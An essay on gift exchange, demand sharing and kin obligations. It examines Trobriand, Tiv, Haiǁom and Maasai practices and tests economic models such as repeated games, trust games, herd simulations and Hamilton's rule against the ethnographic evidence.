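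| The married women of a dead man's line | Bundles of banana leaves and banana-leaf skirts | Guests at his funeral | They act as the true owners of the line, and the bundles also count as a return for yams |

Every man therefore gardens for his sister and depends on his wife's brother for much of his own food. Gregory reproduces counts of yam gifts from 1950 that show how little this adds to the food supply. In each of five villages, the number of gifts received was within twelve of the number given. Only the chief received far more than he gave, 76 gifts against three. At roughly 750 pounds of yams a gift, his surplus was about 55,000 pounds, which he displayed and later gave away at ceremonies. The village totals don't show how each household fared, but if people had wanted only yams, most of them could have kept their own.

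### Why people make the return

Mauss's own explanation came from the Maori of New Zealand. In the accounts he read, a valuable carries *hau*, a part of the giver's spiritual essence that strives to go back where it came from, and a person who keeps the valuable without making a return may die. Mauss called this the spirit of the gift. The anthropologist Raymond Firth, who also studied the Maori, objected that they did not believe the *hau* had any such power to act, and that Mauss had confused the *hau* of the gift with that of the giver. Even if Mauss read the Maori correctly, the *hau* would explain why people make returns but not why they must give or accept gifts.

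*Crime and Custom in Savage Society* (Malinowski, 1926) offers a more worldly reason. It describes coastal villages that supply fish to inland villages and get vegetables back. Each man has a fixed partner in the other village, and neither may refuse, delay or skimp. Malinowski argues that they comply because each side needs the other's food and can stop supplying its own. Shame and ambition also encourage people to meet their obligations. For example, the yams that a man grows for his sister are heaped in public, where the whole district can admire them or laugh at them.

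This idea has a modern form in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Suppose a load of food costs 2 points to supply and is worth 5 to the partner who gets it. If a fisherman and a gardener both deliver, each gains 3 points a season. A fisherman who takes the vegetables and keeps his fish gains 5, but the gardener never comes back. Let δ be what a point next season is worth to the fisherman now, allowing for impatience and for the chance that the partnership will end anyway. Then

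value of making the return every season = 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

value of cheating now = 5

He does at least as well by making the return as by cheating whenever δ is at least 0.4. At δ = 0.8, the partnership is worth 15 points, three times what he could get by cheating. At δ = 0.2, it is worth only 3.75, so he does better to keep the fish.

The model does not assume spirits or kindness, and it makes the risky prediction that exchange should survive only where people do not know when it will end. If both men know which season will be the last, the fisherman has no reason to deliver in it. The gardener can foresee this, so he will not deliver either. Neither then has anything to lose by cheating in the season before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season, back to the first.

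Some of Malinowski's evidence fits the game well. He found that Trobrianders evaded their obligations when they could do so without losing prestige or future gains, "exactly as a civilized business man would do", and that men who persistently ignored them became outcasts. But he had reported earlier that a husband's return gifts were irregular and worth less than the yams he received from his wife's brothers. If he gave nothing in return, the brothers still had to bring the yams, whereas in the game they would stop.

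A defender can enlarge the game to include the nephews' help in later years and the neighbours' scorn. Malinowski did much the same in 1926. He had once listed a father's presents to his children and a husband's to his wife as "pure gifts", but now called this a mistake because the services of husband, wife, children and wife's brother balanced over a lifetime. But nobody had added them up, and over a long enough period, with an open enough list of services, it is hard to see what would count as an imbalance. Yan quotes a later anthropologist, Geoffrey MacCormack, who complained that calling every exchange reciprocal hides the differences between exchanges.

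Gregory starts with the kind of debt an exchange creates. Suppose A gives B a pig and B gives A a shell on the same day. If this is a trade, the payments cancel and neither owes the other anything. If these are gifts, each giver keeps a claim on what he gave, so each now owes the other. B can clear his debt only with a pig or something of the same rank, and A can clear his only with a shell. Gregory calls these gift-debts, which connect two people, and distinguishes them from commodity-debts, which connect two things by a price. In *biki*, a gift system among the Hausa of Northern Nigeria, someone who gave threshed grain must get threshed grain back. This would be pointless as barter, since both sides already have grain.

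Annette Weiner, who did fieldwork in the Trobriands half a century after Malinowski, thought the whole debate had concentrated on the wrong objects. In her theory of keeping-while-giving, people take part in exchange to protect the few possessions they must not lose, the ones that mark their family identity. *Inalienable Wealth* quotes her on possessions that a group lends to people of other lines, who become temporary kin. The group must later reclaim these possessions, often through descendants who had no part in the original giving.

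Such a claim is hard to model as a game between two partners, because both may be dead when the return falls due. The model could instead treat family lines as the players, since they last much longer. The mathematics would then work, but the theory would change, because the person who gives up the heirloom would be serving an interest that is not obviously his own. Sindzingre (2017) argues in *Understanding the Concept of Gift in Economics* that critics of economics should press this point. Even if people always act out of interest, critics have to ask whose interest it is, and groups with shared norms exist before any individual is in a position to be selfish.

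Malinowski's account seems the best of the four for the exchange of fish and vegetables, since both villages needed the food and either could stop supplying the other. It becomes less convincing as the goods matter less.

### The case against exchange models

Several of these observations combine into an argument that exchange models miss the point of a gift:

1. Settling a debt in full leaves both people free to end the relationship.
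2. People make return gifts in order to continue the relationship.
3. So handing back an identical gift at once is a different act from giving something else later, even if the goods are worth the same.
4. An exchange model that counts only what the goods are worth treats the two acts as equal.
5. Such a model therefore leaves out something that matters to the people involved.

The Tiv of Nigeria best illustrate the first two premises. *On the Moral Grounds of Economic Relations* (Graeber, 2010) retells how the anthropologist Laura Bohannan's new neighbours brought her corn, tomatoes, a chicken and a handful of peanuts. Two women explained that she had to give something back for each present. In return for three eggs, she could give something worth roughly as much, or even money after a decent interval, as long as it was not the exact price of the eggs. Returning nothing would make her a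 parasite, while returning the exact value would suggest that she wanted no more to do with the neighbour. Tiv women walked miles to return a handful of okra, and because the gifts never quite balanced, somebody always had a reason to visit.

The usual authority for the third premise is the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who worked among the Kabyle of Algeria. In *Outline of a Theory of Practice* (1972), Bourdieu argued that a return gift has to be delayed and different, because giving the same object straight back amounts to refusing it. The delay also lets each person treat the gift as generous, although both know that a return will come. A theorist who treats the two gifts as a single swap leaves out the delay and much of what the two people were doing. Yan found the same rule in China, where handing back the same gift is an insult.

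Suppose the woman abroad sends her brother 300 dollars and he sends 300 dollars back the next morning. Neither has lost anything except the fees, but she would probably ring her mother to ask what was wrong. If he sent her a winter coat in November instead, she would take it quite differently. Since people usually prefer to have things sooner, an exchange model should rate the prompt refund above an equally valuable coat that comes months later, which is the reverse of how she would see them.

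However, the first premise is not true everywhere. Among the Eastern Abelam of New Guinea, according to Gregory, men give their ceremonial partners large quantities of decorated yams and get exactly the same quantity back, and the partnerships continue. The Wamira, also of New Guinea, repay a hind leg of pork with another two or three years later, and the giver shouts whether the meat pays off an old debt or creates a new one. So an exact return ends a relationship only where people take it as a sign of wanting to leave.

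Bourdieu's rule that an immediate and identical return is a refusal has exceptions. Malinowski recorded a stage in Trobriand mourning at which a dead man's kin and his widow's brothers give each other a valuable and then, on the same day, give the same object back. The exchange model doesn't explain this custom either, because both sides end up with what they started with, which the model counts as nothing having happened.

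The fourth premise applies only to simple exchange models. A player in a repeated game cares whether the partnership continues, and can take prompt repayment as a sign that it is over. A repeated-game model can also explain the okra as a small contribution to mutual insurance, since Tiv neighbours on good terms could count on one another in an emergency. Graeber also classes these gifts between neighbours as exchange, because either side can end the arrangement, and distinguishes them from relations in which people would find it offensive to keep accounts at all. The argument defeats a model in which people only swap goods, but it shows only that a model of continuing partnership must include partners who value something besides the goods or expect help that nobody has promised.

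In another economic model, the giver cares how well off the other person is. Sindzingre explains that standard versions of this theory treat all voluntary transfers as perfect substitutes. The theory implies that if a government delivered the same yams to the sister, her brother would be content to grow fewer. That seems wrong, because one of Malinowski's informants said that the brother's heap of yams means "Look what I have done for my sister and her family". A preference model can represent the difference if it includes a term for who gave what, which allows it to rank the coat in November above the refund.

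That ranking is harder to infer and use. A bank record would show the dates and amounts of the transfers, but an observer with only the yearly totals could not tell a refusal from a return. Suppose the AI system that manages the woman's money sees that her brother sends her 50 dollars every birthday. It could deduct the 50 from her next transfer, cancel his payment and save them a fee. Both would have the same money as before, or slightly more, but neither would have given the other a birthday present.

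### Three hard cases

In parts of India, Hindus of the dominant caste give presents called *dan* to people of lower castes at certain rituals, and the recipients must not return them. In the anthropologist Gloria Raheja's account, as Yan summarises it, the gift carries away the donor's illness, death or bad luck, so accepting it is like swallowing poison. *Dan* is a problem for Mauss because the gift has a spirit but must not be returned. Jonathan Parry concluded that spirit and reciprocity don't occur together as Mauss's theory says, since Indian gifts have a spirit but aren't reciprocated, and gifts that are reciprocated elsewhere show little sign of one. *Dan* is also a problem for Malinowski, because nobody gives it in the hope of a return or returns it for fear of losing a partner.

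Exchange models fit the donor's side quite well, since the donor can be seen as paying someone to take the misfortune away. But the recipients accept because caste requires it, and Raheja saw the flow of such gifts as a means of domination. An observer who inferred preferences from behaviour alone might conclude from years of acceptance that the recipients valued the goods more than they minded the misfortune. That could be true of some of them, but their acceptance is poor evidence for it when they are not free to refuse.

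Gifts in rural China are a problem for a different set of theories, including Weiner's. In the village that Yan studied, people gave money, wine, cigarettes and canned food. They bought the goods in shops and expected recipients to use them up, so there was no heirloom to reclaim and no ancestral claim on the gift. Yet households spent about 20% of their income on gifts, which shows that money and shop-bought goods can carry heavy obligations. Like the woman's bank statements, this figure doesn't show why people met those obligations.

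*Moka* is a contest of pig-giving around Mount Hagen in the New Guinea highlands. If A gives B 100 pigs and B later gives back 110, the first 100 clear B's debt and the other 10 are a new gift that puts A in debt. Gregory points out that if this were a loan at 10% interest, B would need all 110 to clear the debt. If A then gives 30, 10 of them clear A's debt and 20 put B in debt. B may answer with 60, which leaves A owing 40. The man who has given more is ahead, so the two take turns in the lead, and a man who returns only what he owes gains no prestige.

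Gregory concludes that such a man is the opposite of a capitalist, because he tries to give away as much as possible rather than take in as much as possible. This is a good argument against the view that he wants pigs, but a preference model can still describe him, since he is maximising something. Even an exchange model does quite well with *moka*, which is the closest of the three cases to a purchase. By Gregory's own account, the ambitious giver wants a large following of people who are in his debt, so one could say that he exchanges pigs for followers.

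### Old gifts and new ones

Yan contrasts the collective gifts of places like the Trobriands with the modern individual gift, which people imagine as a token of affection that carries no obligation, but judges the differences "more rhetorical than behavioural, and more in degree than in kind". Families who say that Christmas presents carry no obligation still notice who gave nothing, and research on American gift-giving has found it predictable and socially regulated. Carrier makes a similar point about the general theory in *Gifts and Commodities*, warning that very few real transactions match the pure idea of a gift or of a commodity. Lapavitsas (2022), in *Commodity versus Gift as Metaphor for Market versus Non-Market Relations*, argues that commodities, too, rest on relations outside the market and give rise to new ones.

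Yan's judgement seems right about the duty to make a return. Someone who gets an unexpected present on Christmas Eve and hurries out to buy one in return would have understood the Tiv women's advice. The judgement is less convincing about what happens to people who fail in that duty. Someone who never sends a card may lose a few friends, while the Trobriander who ignored his obligations, in Malinowski's account, lost his place in society. The judgement also fits *dan* badly, because a gift that nobody may return is hard to place on a scale of how strictly people must return gifts.

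The two kinds of gift also occur together. Younger people in Yan's village have begun to give presents to celebrate a friend's promotion, or just out of fondness, and these rarely start a long series of return gifts. The gifts their parents give at weddings and funerals come with a much firmer expectation of return.

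## Sharing on demand and giving according to need

The Tiv women who walked miles with a handful of okra were responding to an earlier gift. In other places, people give food or tobacco to someone because that person is there and has none, even if the person has given them nothing and may never do so. Peterson (1993) named this practice "demand sharing". Foragers, who live by hunting and gathering, generally think that people should be generous, but Peterson observed that much of their sharing starts with a demand rather than an offer. The demand may be a spoken request or an open hand, or someone may sit down by the fire and wait. Peterson also argued that people use demands to test relationships and give them substance. For example, a man who asks his cousin for tobacco finds out whether the cousin still treats him as family.

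### Two containers of tobacco

The anthropologist Thomas Widlok has worked for about thirty years with the Haiǁom, a San people of northern Namibia who used to live mainly by foraging. *Hide and Seek a Share* (Widlok, 2023) describes what a man called Tsab does when Widlok gives him tobacco. Tsab puts most of it in a snuff tin and a little in a pouch. His neighbours know he has just been lucky, and they come over with their hands out. He brings out the pouch and gives each of them a pinch, smaller every time, but keeps the tin hidden for as long as he can.

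The Haiǁom have a word, *ǂgona*, for hanging around waiting for a share, which does not always work. In *Sharing*, Widlok (2013) describes a visitor who kept remarking how hungry she was while other people ate, got nothing and went home. A little later another visitor arrived, loudly demanded food and took some from a plate. On another occasion, a man called Davib received three onions. A neighbour grabbed one and walked off, saying he needed it for his sauce. Davib told him to bring it back, then gave up.

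People usually demand things the owner can spare, and an owner can reasonably refuse to give up the clothes he is wearing. Timing also affects how much an owner has to share. The Haiǁom bury one kind of fruit in warm sand to ripen, and whoever buried it decides when to dig it up. He can eat it all if nobody is around, but if others are there, he may keep a few and has to give up the rest.

Widlok concludes that the motive to give can be separate from the transfer. Davib, for example, gave up an onion that he wanted to keep. A Haiǁom man who spends days making a knife for a friend far away wants to give it, but Widlok classes the knife as a gift of the kind Mauss described, which requires something in return.

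### The case that sharing is not exchange

James Woodburn titled his chapter in Hann's collection *Property relations* "Sharing is not a form of exchange". According to Widlok, Woodburn argues that people who share in this way are not meeting an obligation to a particular relative, and that the share does not commit anyone for the future. Widlok adds that people play down the giver's role. They may send a child with the food or make fun of the portion, and they usually let the taker initiate the sharing. In the Kula, by contrast, a man remembers for years who gave him which armshells.

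Both anthropologists therefore object to Sahlins, who classed such sharing as "generalized reciprocity" and expected it mainly among close kin. They object partly to the word "reciprocity", which means that something comes back. It loses that meaning when it covers everything from gifts nobody returns to theft. Widlok prefers the neutral word "transfer", which the anthropologist Robert Hunt proposed.

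Social closeness is a poor guide to who gets a share. Haiǁom share with whoever is present, including distant visitors and anthropologists, and they hide things from close relatives as well as from neighbours. Fred Myers found the same hiding among the Pintupi of Australia.

Widlok suggests that the obligation to share comes from the situation, and that anyone can end up giving or receiving. After a kill, the hunters share the meat among themselves. Back in camp, they share it with the people who lent them arrows or told them where the animals were. Once the meat is cooked, anyone hungry can have some. A man who was given meat an hour ago now has meat himself, so he has to let the next person take some.

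An exchange theorist will notice that this man can expect to be fed tomorrow. Widlok accepts that counting one-way and two-way transfers does not settle the matter, because the count depends on how long one watches. The better argument for Woodburn's view is that a hungry person can claim a share without having given anything and owes nothing afterwards. Widlok finds that Haiǁom do remember who has shared with them and consider this when deciding whether to address someone as close kin, and that past sharing affects whether people expect more of it. They do not keep accounts, but others will probably become more distant from someone who always refuses.

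### What an observer would infer

Tsab gives tobacco to every neighbour who asks, so to an observer who sees only the tobacco he gives away, he would seem to care more about his neighbours' smoking than his own. An observer who could also see his tin would conclude the opposite, because Tsab keeps most of the tobacco when he can do so without being seen. These choices contradict each other only if keeping tobacco that nobody knows about is the same option as refusing it to a neighbour who asks.

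If the options differ, one utility function can cover both giving tobacco and hiding it. Let *t* be how much Tsab values a pinch of tobacco and *c* how strongly he prefers not to refuse someone to his face. He gives when *c* is larger than *t*, and he hides the tin so that nobody asks. This represents his behaviour well, but it doesn't explain *c*, which could be embarrassment, fear of a quarrel, or his own view that his neighbour has a fair claim, since all three would produce the same transfers.

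Some evidence supports the less flattering explanations. Several of Tsab's neighbours who have become farm labourers now put sheets of corrugated iron round their cooking fires, which keeps visitors away and reduces the need for secret pouches. People also complain constantly that others no longer share as they should, but this is weaker evidence, because anyone who hopes to be given tobacco has a reason to complain. What people say about their own dilemmas is more informative. In discussions with Widlok, San people said that it is good to keep things safe for later and also good to answer a legitimate demand, and that you have to know the details of a case to judge it. They objected to a man keeping his store out of reach after others had asked properly, but not to his having a store or parting with it grudgingly.

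The explanation matters when someone acts on it. An AI system that looked after Tsab's tobacco would help him by hiding all of it if he only dislikes awkward moments, but if he accepts his neighbours' claims, hiding it all would turn him into a man who refuses everyone. A system that had seen only the pouch might conclude that he is generous and give away what is in the tin, leaving him nothing to smoke the next day.

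Governments have acted on such interpretations too. In *A genealogy of 'demand sharing'*, Altman traces how Peterson's term moved from anthropology into Australian public debate, where people used it to explain why Indigenous individuals and households lacked control over their resources. This explanation became part of the state's justification for quarantining their welfare income. Demand sharing does weaken an owner's control, as it did in Davib's case. But the owner may not want an outsider to stop it, and records of who ended up with the money could not show whether he does.

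Widlok made a milder mistake of the same kind. At the end of a long stay, he and his wife slaughtered a goat, bought a sack of potatoes and invited everyone to bring a bowl for an equal share. Some people had no bowl, the bowls differed in size, and the groups eating from them kept changing. Everyone still got fed, because people moved between hearths and ate where there was food. The couple had planned equal portions, but the local practice was to let hungry people join in.

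### Osotua and esile

The Maasai, cattle herders of Kenya and Tanzania, give according to need within lasting partnerships called *osotua*, their word for the umbilical cord. Ten Maasai men in Kenya explained how these partnerships work to Cronk (2007) for *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game*, and they agreed on nearly everything. A partnership usually begins when someone asks for something he really needs. He should ask only for what he needs, and his partner should give that much if he can, but no more. Cattle are the usual gift, though almost any good or service will do.

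The same people also lend animals and expect them back, which they call *esile*, or debt. The comparison of the two arrangements below draws on Cronk's interviews and *Need-Based Transfers Enhance Resilience to Shocks* (Campennì, Cronk and Aktipis, 2021).

| | Osotua | Esile |
|---|---|---|
| Why someone asks | He is in need | He wants an animal to sell for cash, or a particular kind for a ceremony |
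| What he owes afterwards | No repayment, but he must help if his partner is ever in need | The debt |
| How long it lasts | For life, and then between the partners' children | Until he repays |
| What people say about it | "It is heavy" | It "is like a bank" |

Osotua partners have a duty to help each other, but the help does not have to balance, even over many years. If one family is always poorer, it may receive nearly all of the help. Cronk's interviewees thought it wrong even to use the verb "to pay" for an osotua gift. The Samburu, who speak the same language, avoid esile with brothers, in-laws and osotua partners. One explained that "you could not argue with them if they don't repay you".

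The Maasai can keep accounts and do so when they think it appropriate. This makes osotua better evidence than a society without debts would be, because unfamiliarity with lending can't explain it. It also means that an observer who sees a cow change hands can't tell from the transfer alone whether it falls under osotua or involves a debt.

### Cronk's trust game

Cronk tested whether the idea of osotua changes what people do with money. In a trust game, one player can give money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player can give some back. Economists usually read the first gift as a measure of trust and the return as a measure of trustworthiness.

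A hundred Maasai men played a game in pairs, fifty games in all. Each man started with 100 Kenyan shillings, about a day's wage. The first player could give some of his money to the second, who received three times that amount. If the first player gave 40, the second then had 220 and could return any part of it. The two men lived in different areas, played on different days and never learned who the other was. In half of the games, the instructions included the extra sentence "This is an osotua game."

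| | No extra sentence | "An osotua game" | One-tailed *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player's gift, as a share of his money | 38.0% | 30.8% | 0.11 |
| Second player's return, as a share of his money | 32.5% | 25.5% | 0.039 |
| All transfers together | 35.3% | 28.2% | 0.024 |
| Return the first player expected | 89.6 shillings | 64.0 shillings | 0.055 |

The men gave less in the osotua games and expected less back. In the ordinary games, first players who gave more expected a larger share of the second player's money in return, as investors would. In the osotua games, this link was weaker and no longer statistically significant, and second players returned a larger share of their money to men who had given them less. Cronk interprets this as a shift away from investment and towards the osotua rule of giving a partner only what he really needs.

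The share a second player returns can fall as the gift grows, even if the sum he returns stays the same. If he always returns 50 shillings, he returns 38% of the 130 he holds after a gift of 10, but only 18% of the 280 he holds after a gift of 60. The men in the osotua games may therefore have rewarded small gifts, or they may have returned what they thought was a decent sum regardless of what they had received, and neither is how people repay an investor.

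The evidence is also thin. Each version had only 25 games, and the size of the first gift explained about 14% of the variation in the share returned. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the extra sentence had no effect. Cronk used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in one direction. Two-tailed tests would double the *p*-values, to about 0.05 for all transfers together and 0.08 for the second players alone. The combined figure also treats the two men in a game as independent, although the second had seen what the first gave. The first 25 men to arrive each day played the ordinary game, so the two groups could have differed from the start, although their average ages and numbers of wives were close. Half of the interviewed men also played, but leaving them out made the differences larger.

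Suppose the effect is real, and an economist who has only the amounts fits a utility function to the second players:

*u* = ln(money he keeps) + *a* × ln(money he gives)

Here *a* is the weight he puts on the other man. He maximizes this function by giving away a share *a*/(1 + *a*) of his money. The average return of 32.5% in the ordinary games implies that *a* is about 0.48, and the 25.5% in the osotua games implies 0.34. The economist would have to conclude that mentioning osotua, one of the most serious bonds in Maasai life, made men care 29% less about each other.

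The function is wrong because it treats every extra shilling as extra kindness, whereas an osotua partner is supposed to give only what is needed. It is easy to make the same mistake about the woman who works abroad. If her brother asks for only 200 dollars one month because that covers the bills, and she sends it, her bank statement will show her giving a third less than usual. A model that included his need would avoid this mistake, but the bank statement doesn't record what he needs.

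### Simulated herds

Cronk, the psychologist Athena Aktipis and others have used computer simulations to study how osotua gifts, which create no debt, affect the herders. In the first, from 2011, simulated households own cattle and live in pairs. Each household starts with 70 animals and needs 64 to feed itself. Herds grow by 3.4% in an average year, but every year each household has a 10% chance of a disaster, which typically kills about 30% of its animals. A household that stays below 64 animals for two years in a row drops out of the simulation.

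Under the osotua rule, a household asks for help only when it has fallen below 64 animals, and only for enough to get back to 64. Its partner gives what it can without falling below 64 itself. For example, a household that loses 30% of its 70 animals has 49 left and asks for 15. A partner with 90 can give all 15 and still have 75.

Campennì and colleagues report that households under this rule outlasted both those that never shared and those that asked, or gave, at the same average rate but without regard to need. The benefit therefore depended on when households transferred cattle, as well as how many they transferred.

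In a 2016 simulation, again of pairs, households that gave according to need (osotua) did better than those that lent (esile). Campennì and colleagues then simulated networks of 30 to 100 households. Under the lending rule, a borrower repays as soon as it can do so without its herd falling below 64. It can't borrow again from a partner it still owes, and a lender that hasn't been repaid after five years never lends to it again.

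This rule is harsh for a household that has borrowed 15 animals. To repay them all and keep 64, it needs 79, which takes more than six years of average growth, and it has about an even chance of another disaster in that time. Campennì and colleagues attribute the advantage of need-based giving to lenders cutting ties under the other rule. But varying how long lenders waited for repayment, from one year to fifty, made little difference, so the ban on borrowing twice may matter more than the loss of the tie.

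They compared the rules in 264 settings, running each rule 10,000 times per setting, and lending was not reliably better in any of them. But osotua's advantage was modest. In one common type of network, with 30 households and one disaster in ten striking everybody at once, a randomly chosen osotua run ended with more survivors than a randomly chosen lending run about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With 100 households, the figure was 52%. Larger networks helped households under both rules, so the choice of rule made less difference.

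Shared disasters did much more damage. As a larger proportion of disasters struck everyone at once, survival fell under both rules. Above about 70%, the rules performed equally badly, because nobody can give according to need when everyone is in need. The Maasai experienced something similar in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when drought and epidemics among people and cattle brought on a period they call *Emutai*, "the wiping out". Social relations broke down, and sections of the Maasai fought one another.

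These simulated households always follow the rules, but real people may not. *In need-based sharing, sharing is more important than need* (Lightner, Pisor and Hagen, 2023) rebuilt the 2011 model and added two kinds of cheating. Greedy households sometimes ask when they have enough, and stingy ones sometimes refuse when they could give. Greed did almost no harm as long as households also asked when they were in need. Stinginess always lowered survival over fifty years, and it did more damage in larger groups. A group therefore does better when its members give even if they are unsure whether a request is genuine.

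In this model, however, everyone in a group cheated at the same rate. It therefore shows that stingy groups do badly, but not that one stingy household does badly among generous ones. An exchange theorist would need the second result to explain why a selfish herder gives.

Lightner and colleagues also asked 218 Maasai in northern Tanzania to imagine that they had twenty cows and that someone with whom they had osotua asked for help. Some heard that he had lost cattle in a drought, and others that he wanted to pay for a second wife. People offered an average of 2.8 cows after the drought and 2.4 for the marriage, and only one person refused outright. People may give imaginary cows more freely than real ones. Still, the answers suggest that these Maasai apply the rule about need less strictly than Cronk's interviewees stated it, and that they mind a refusal more than a request where the need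 is doubtful. Many said that they had osotua with "everyone", so the careful partnerships described in the Kenyan interviews may be only one form of osotua.

### Insurance, tolerated theft and prestige

An exchange theorist has three main ways to explain all this as exchange. The most obvious is insurance. In the version set out by Bliege Bird, Bird and colleagues (2002), foragers who do not store food share in good times and expect to receive in bad ones. They tested it among the Meriam of the Torres Strait, who fish, collect shellfish and hunt turtles. Larger catches were much more likely to be shared beyond the household that got them, as the theory would predict. But Lightner and colleagues note that most sharing between Meriam households was not returned.

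One-way sharing is weaker evidence against insurance than it seems, because most people who insure a house pay all their lives, never have a fire, and get nothing back. A better test is how each system treats a household known to be a bad risk. A commercial insurer would charge it more or turn it away, whereas an osotua partner is supposed to keep giving even if the household never helps in return.

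Insurance does explain when people use each arrangement. Campennì and colleagues describe ranchers in the American Southwest who trade days of work on predictable jobs such as branding and expect the favour back. When a neighbour is injured or dies, they help, expecting only similar kindness if they ever have such bad luck. Like the Maasai, they keep track of what is owed only for needs they can foresee.

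Another explanation, tolerated theft, does not require the giver to get anything in return. Winterhalder (1997) sets out the idea, which comes from the anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones, in *Gifts Given, Gifts Taken*. The more food someone already has, the less another portion is worth to them, so a hungry person will fight harder for it than a full one. Suppose a hunter has ten portions of meat, his companion has none, and *q* portions are worth √*q* to either man. The first portion is worth 1 to the companion, while the hunter loses only 0.16 by giving it up. Portions keep changing hands until each man has five, when the next one would be worth slightly more to the hunter than to his companion. The total value of the meat rises from 3.2 to 4.5, although neither man meant to be kind.

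This theory fits the case of Davib's onions fairly well, since he still had two and the third was not worth a fight. Widlok objects that most sharing involves ordinary food, not the glut of meat after a big kill, but the theory needs only a difference in how much two people want something. The Aché of South America are harder to explain. They share large animals most widely, as the theory predicts. But Kim Hill and Hillard Kaplan found that they often saved food for absent people, who could not threaten anyone, that stronger men did not seem to get larger portions, and that hunters received less than others. Winterhalder replies that Blurton Jones was explaining how sharing might have begun, and that the evidence does not rule this out. That is fair, but it implies that something else keeps sharing going now.

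The anthropologist Frank Marlowe distinguishes tolerated scrounging from theft because the scrounger can appeal to a feeling that he is entitled to a share. Davib's neighbour said, without threatening him, that he needed the onion for his sauce. This defence would have made no sense if needing something gave nobody a claim to it.

The remaining explanation is prestige. A hunter may give meat away to win admiration, which can bring him allies or lovers. Blurton Jones added that people who live off a good hunter have every reason to praise him so that he keeps hunting. Among the !Kung San, though, people make fun of the hunter's meat, and anthropologists usually explain this as a way to stop him from becoming arrogant. A defender of the prestige explanation can answer that nobody would bother to mock the meat unless it did bring prestige. This may well be right about large game, but it does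 little to explain the sharing of tobacco, because nobody gains much prestige by giving his neighbours smaller and smaller pinches of something he got from an anthropologist.

Of the three, insurance explains the most about osotua, and the simulations give good reason to think that the practice helps herders survive. This doesn't mean that the Maasai think like insurers. Some clearly do think about risk when they choose partners, since people often look for someone in a different ecological zone, where drought and cattle disease are less likely to strike at the same time. But once the partnership exists, a herder only has to ask whether his partner is in need and whether he can spare the animals. Simulated households that follow only this rule don't forecast disasters or record who has given what, and they survive at least as well as the ones that keep accounts.

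An adviser who took the insurance theory as a description of what the herders value could therefore harm them. He might work out which partner had taken the most cattle and advise a herder to drop that partner. If the herder did so, he would break a bond that his children were supposed to inherit and have one fewer partner to ask for help after the next drought.

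## Obligations to kin

Duties to kin differ from most other duties in three ways. People usually acquire them without choosing to. A Maasai herder, for example, can choose his osotua partners but not his brothers. Each duty is to a particular person, so helping a needier stranger does not fulfill it. The duties also outlast affection, so a brother can still have a claim on a sister who no longer likes him.

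All three features have exceptions. People choose to adopt, and in many societies they choose whom to marry, though they don't choose their in-laws. The second feature is easy to exaggerate. If the woman who works abroad gave this month's 300 dollars to a starving family in her home town, her brother might agree that she had done right. But she would still owe him an explanation, though she has never owed that family one for the months when she sent the money to him.

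It is well established that people favour relatives, but this is a weaker claim than that they have obligations to them. Archambault, Kalenscher and de Laat (2019), in *Generosity and livelihoods*, asked 314 adults in Maasai communities in southern Kenya to share out imaginary money, milk, cattle and other goods. The participants ranked family closest to them, ahead of friends and members of their clan, and gave less as social distance grew. The experiment did not vary how badly the recipients needed the goods, so it can't show what people do when kinship and need conflict.

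The philosopher Jane English rejected the third feature in a 1979 essay. She argued that grown children owe their parents what friends owe each other, and that these duties end if the friendship does. Her account fits some families well, but it fits less well with people who pay for the funeral of a father they had not spoken to in years.

### What makes someone kin

The anthropologist Meyer Fortes, who worked among the Tallensi of northern Ghana, thought that kinship everywhere carries a rule he called the axiom of amity. In *Kinship and the Social Order* (1969), he described it as "prescriptive altruism", meaning that relatives must support each other because they are relatives, without demanding an equal return. The rule concerns conduct, and Fortes knew that relatives quarrel. It is an axiom because people do not derive it from anything else. If someone asks a man why he feeds his brother,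 and he says "he's my brother", he thinks he has given a complete answer.

David Schneider objected that anthropologists had assumed everyone shared the European idea that blood makes people kin. In *A Critique of the Study of Kinship* (1984), he withdrew his own earlier description of a relationship on the Pacific island of Yap as one between father and son. The younger man held his position by working for the older one and obeying him, and could lose it if he failed to. When the older man grew frail and dependent, the two swapped the terms they used for each other. On this account, the Yapese tie depended more on what the men did than on who had fathered whom. That makes it look less like an inescapable duty and a little more like an exchange, although it lasted most of a lifetime.

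Sahlins, whose scale of reciprocity put close kin at the generous end, later tried to define kinship to cover both kinds of case. *What Kinship Is—And Is Not* (2013) calls it "mutuality of being", meaning that kin take part in each other's existence, whether through birth, feeding, shared land or a shared name, so that what happens to one also happens to the others. If the woman abroad and her brother are kin in this sense, sending him 300 dollars is closer to moving her own money around than to giving it away. The definition easily covers adoption and Yap. But it is loose enough to include old friends and soldiers who served together, and it does not easily explain why so many relatives hide money from each other.

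### Hamilton's rule

Biologists explain help between relatives in another way. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton showed that natural selection can favour a gene for helping, even at a cost to the helper, if the help goes to others who are likely to carry the same gene. The condition is

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of surviving offspring the helper can expect to lose by helping, and *b* is the number the recipient can expect to gain. Relatedness, *r*, is roughly the chance that the two share a given gene through recent common descent. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for an aunt and her nephew, and 1/8 for first cousins.

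Suppose an act of help reduces the helper's offspring by 0.2 and increases the recipient's by 0.6. For a brother, relatedness times benefit (*rb*) is 0.3, which is more than 0.2, so selection favours helping. For a nephew it is 0.15 and for a cousin 0.075, both too low for selection to favour helping. The benefit would have to exceed 0.8 for the nephew and 1.6 for the cousin.

The rule explains why people in so many societies help close relatives more than distant ones, and why parents will do a great deal for children who may never repay them. It does less well with the woman's frail mother. The mother's relatedness to her daughter is 1/2, but she will have no more children, so *b* is close to zero unless she helps to raise her grandchildren. The rule also has trouble with in-laws, whose relatedness is usually about zero. A biologist can answer that a woman's children are her mother-in-law's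 grandchildren, which gives the two women a common genetic interest. That works for couples with children, but it does not explain why a childless widow might still owe her husband's parents anything.

Joan Silk found in 1980 that most adopters in the Pacific islands, where people often hand a child over to another household, were close relatives of the child, as the rule would predict. Adoption had once been the main evidence against the rule. Fosterage among the Gonja of northern Ghana, which Esther Goody studied, also keeps children mostly within the family. But the rule predicts only who takes the child in. If the adopted son then owes his new parents everything a born son would, his duty no longer depends on how closely he is related to them.

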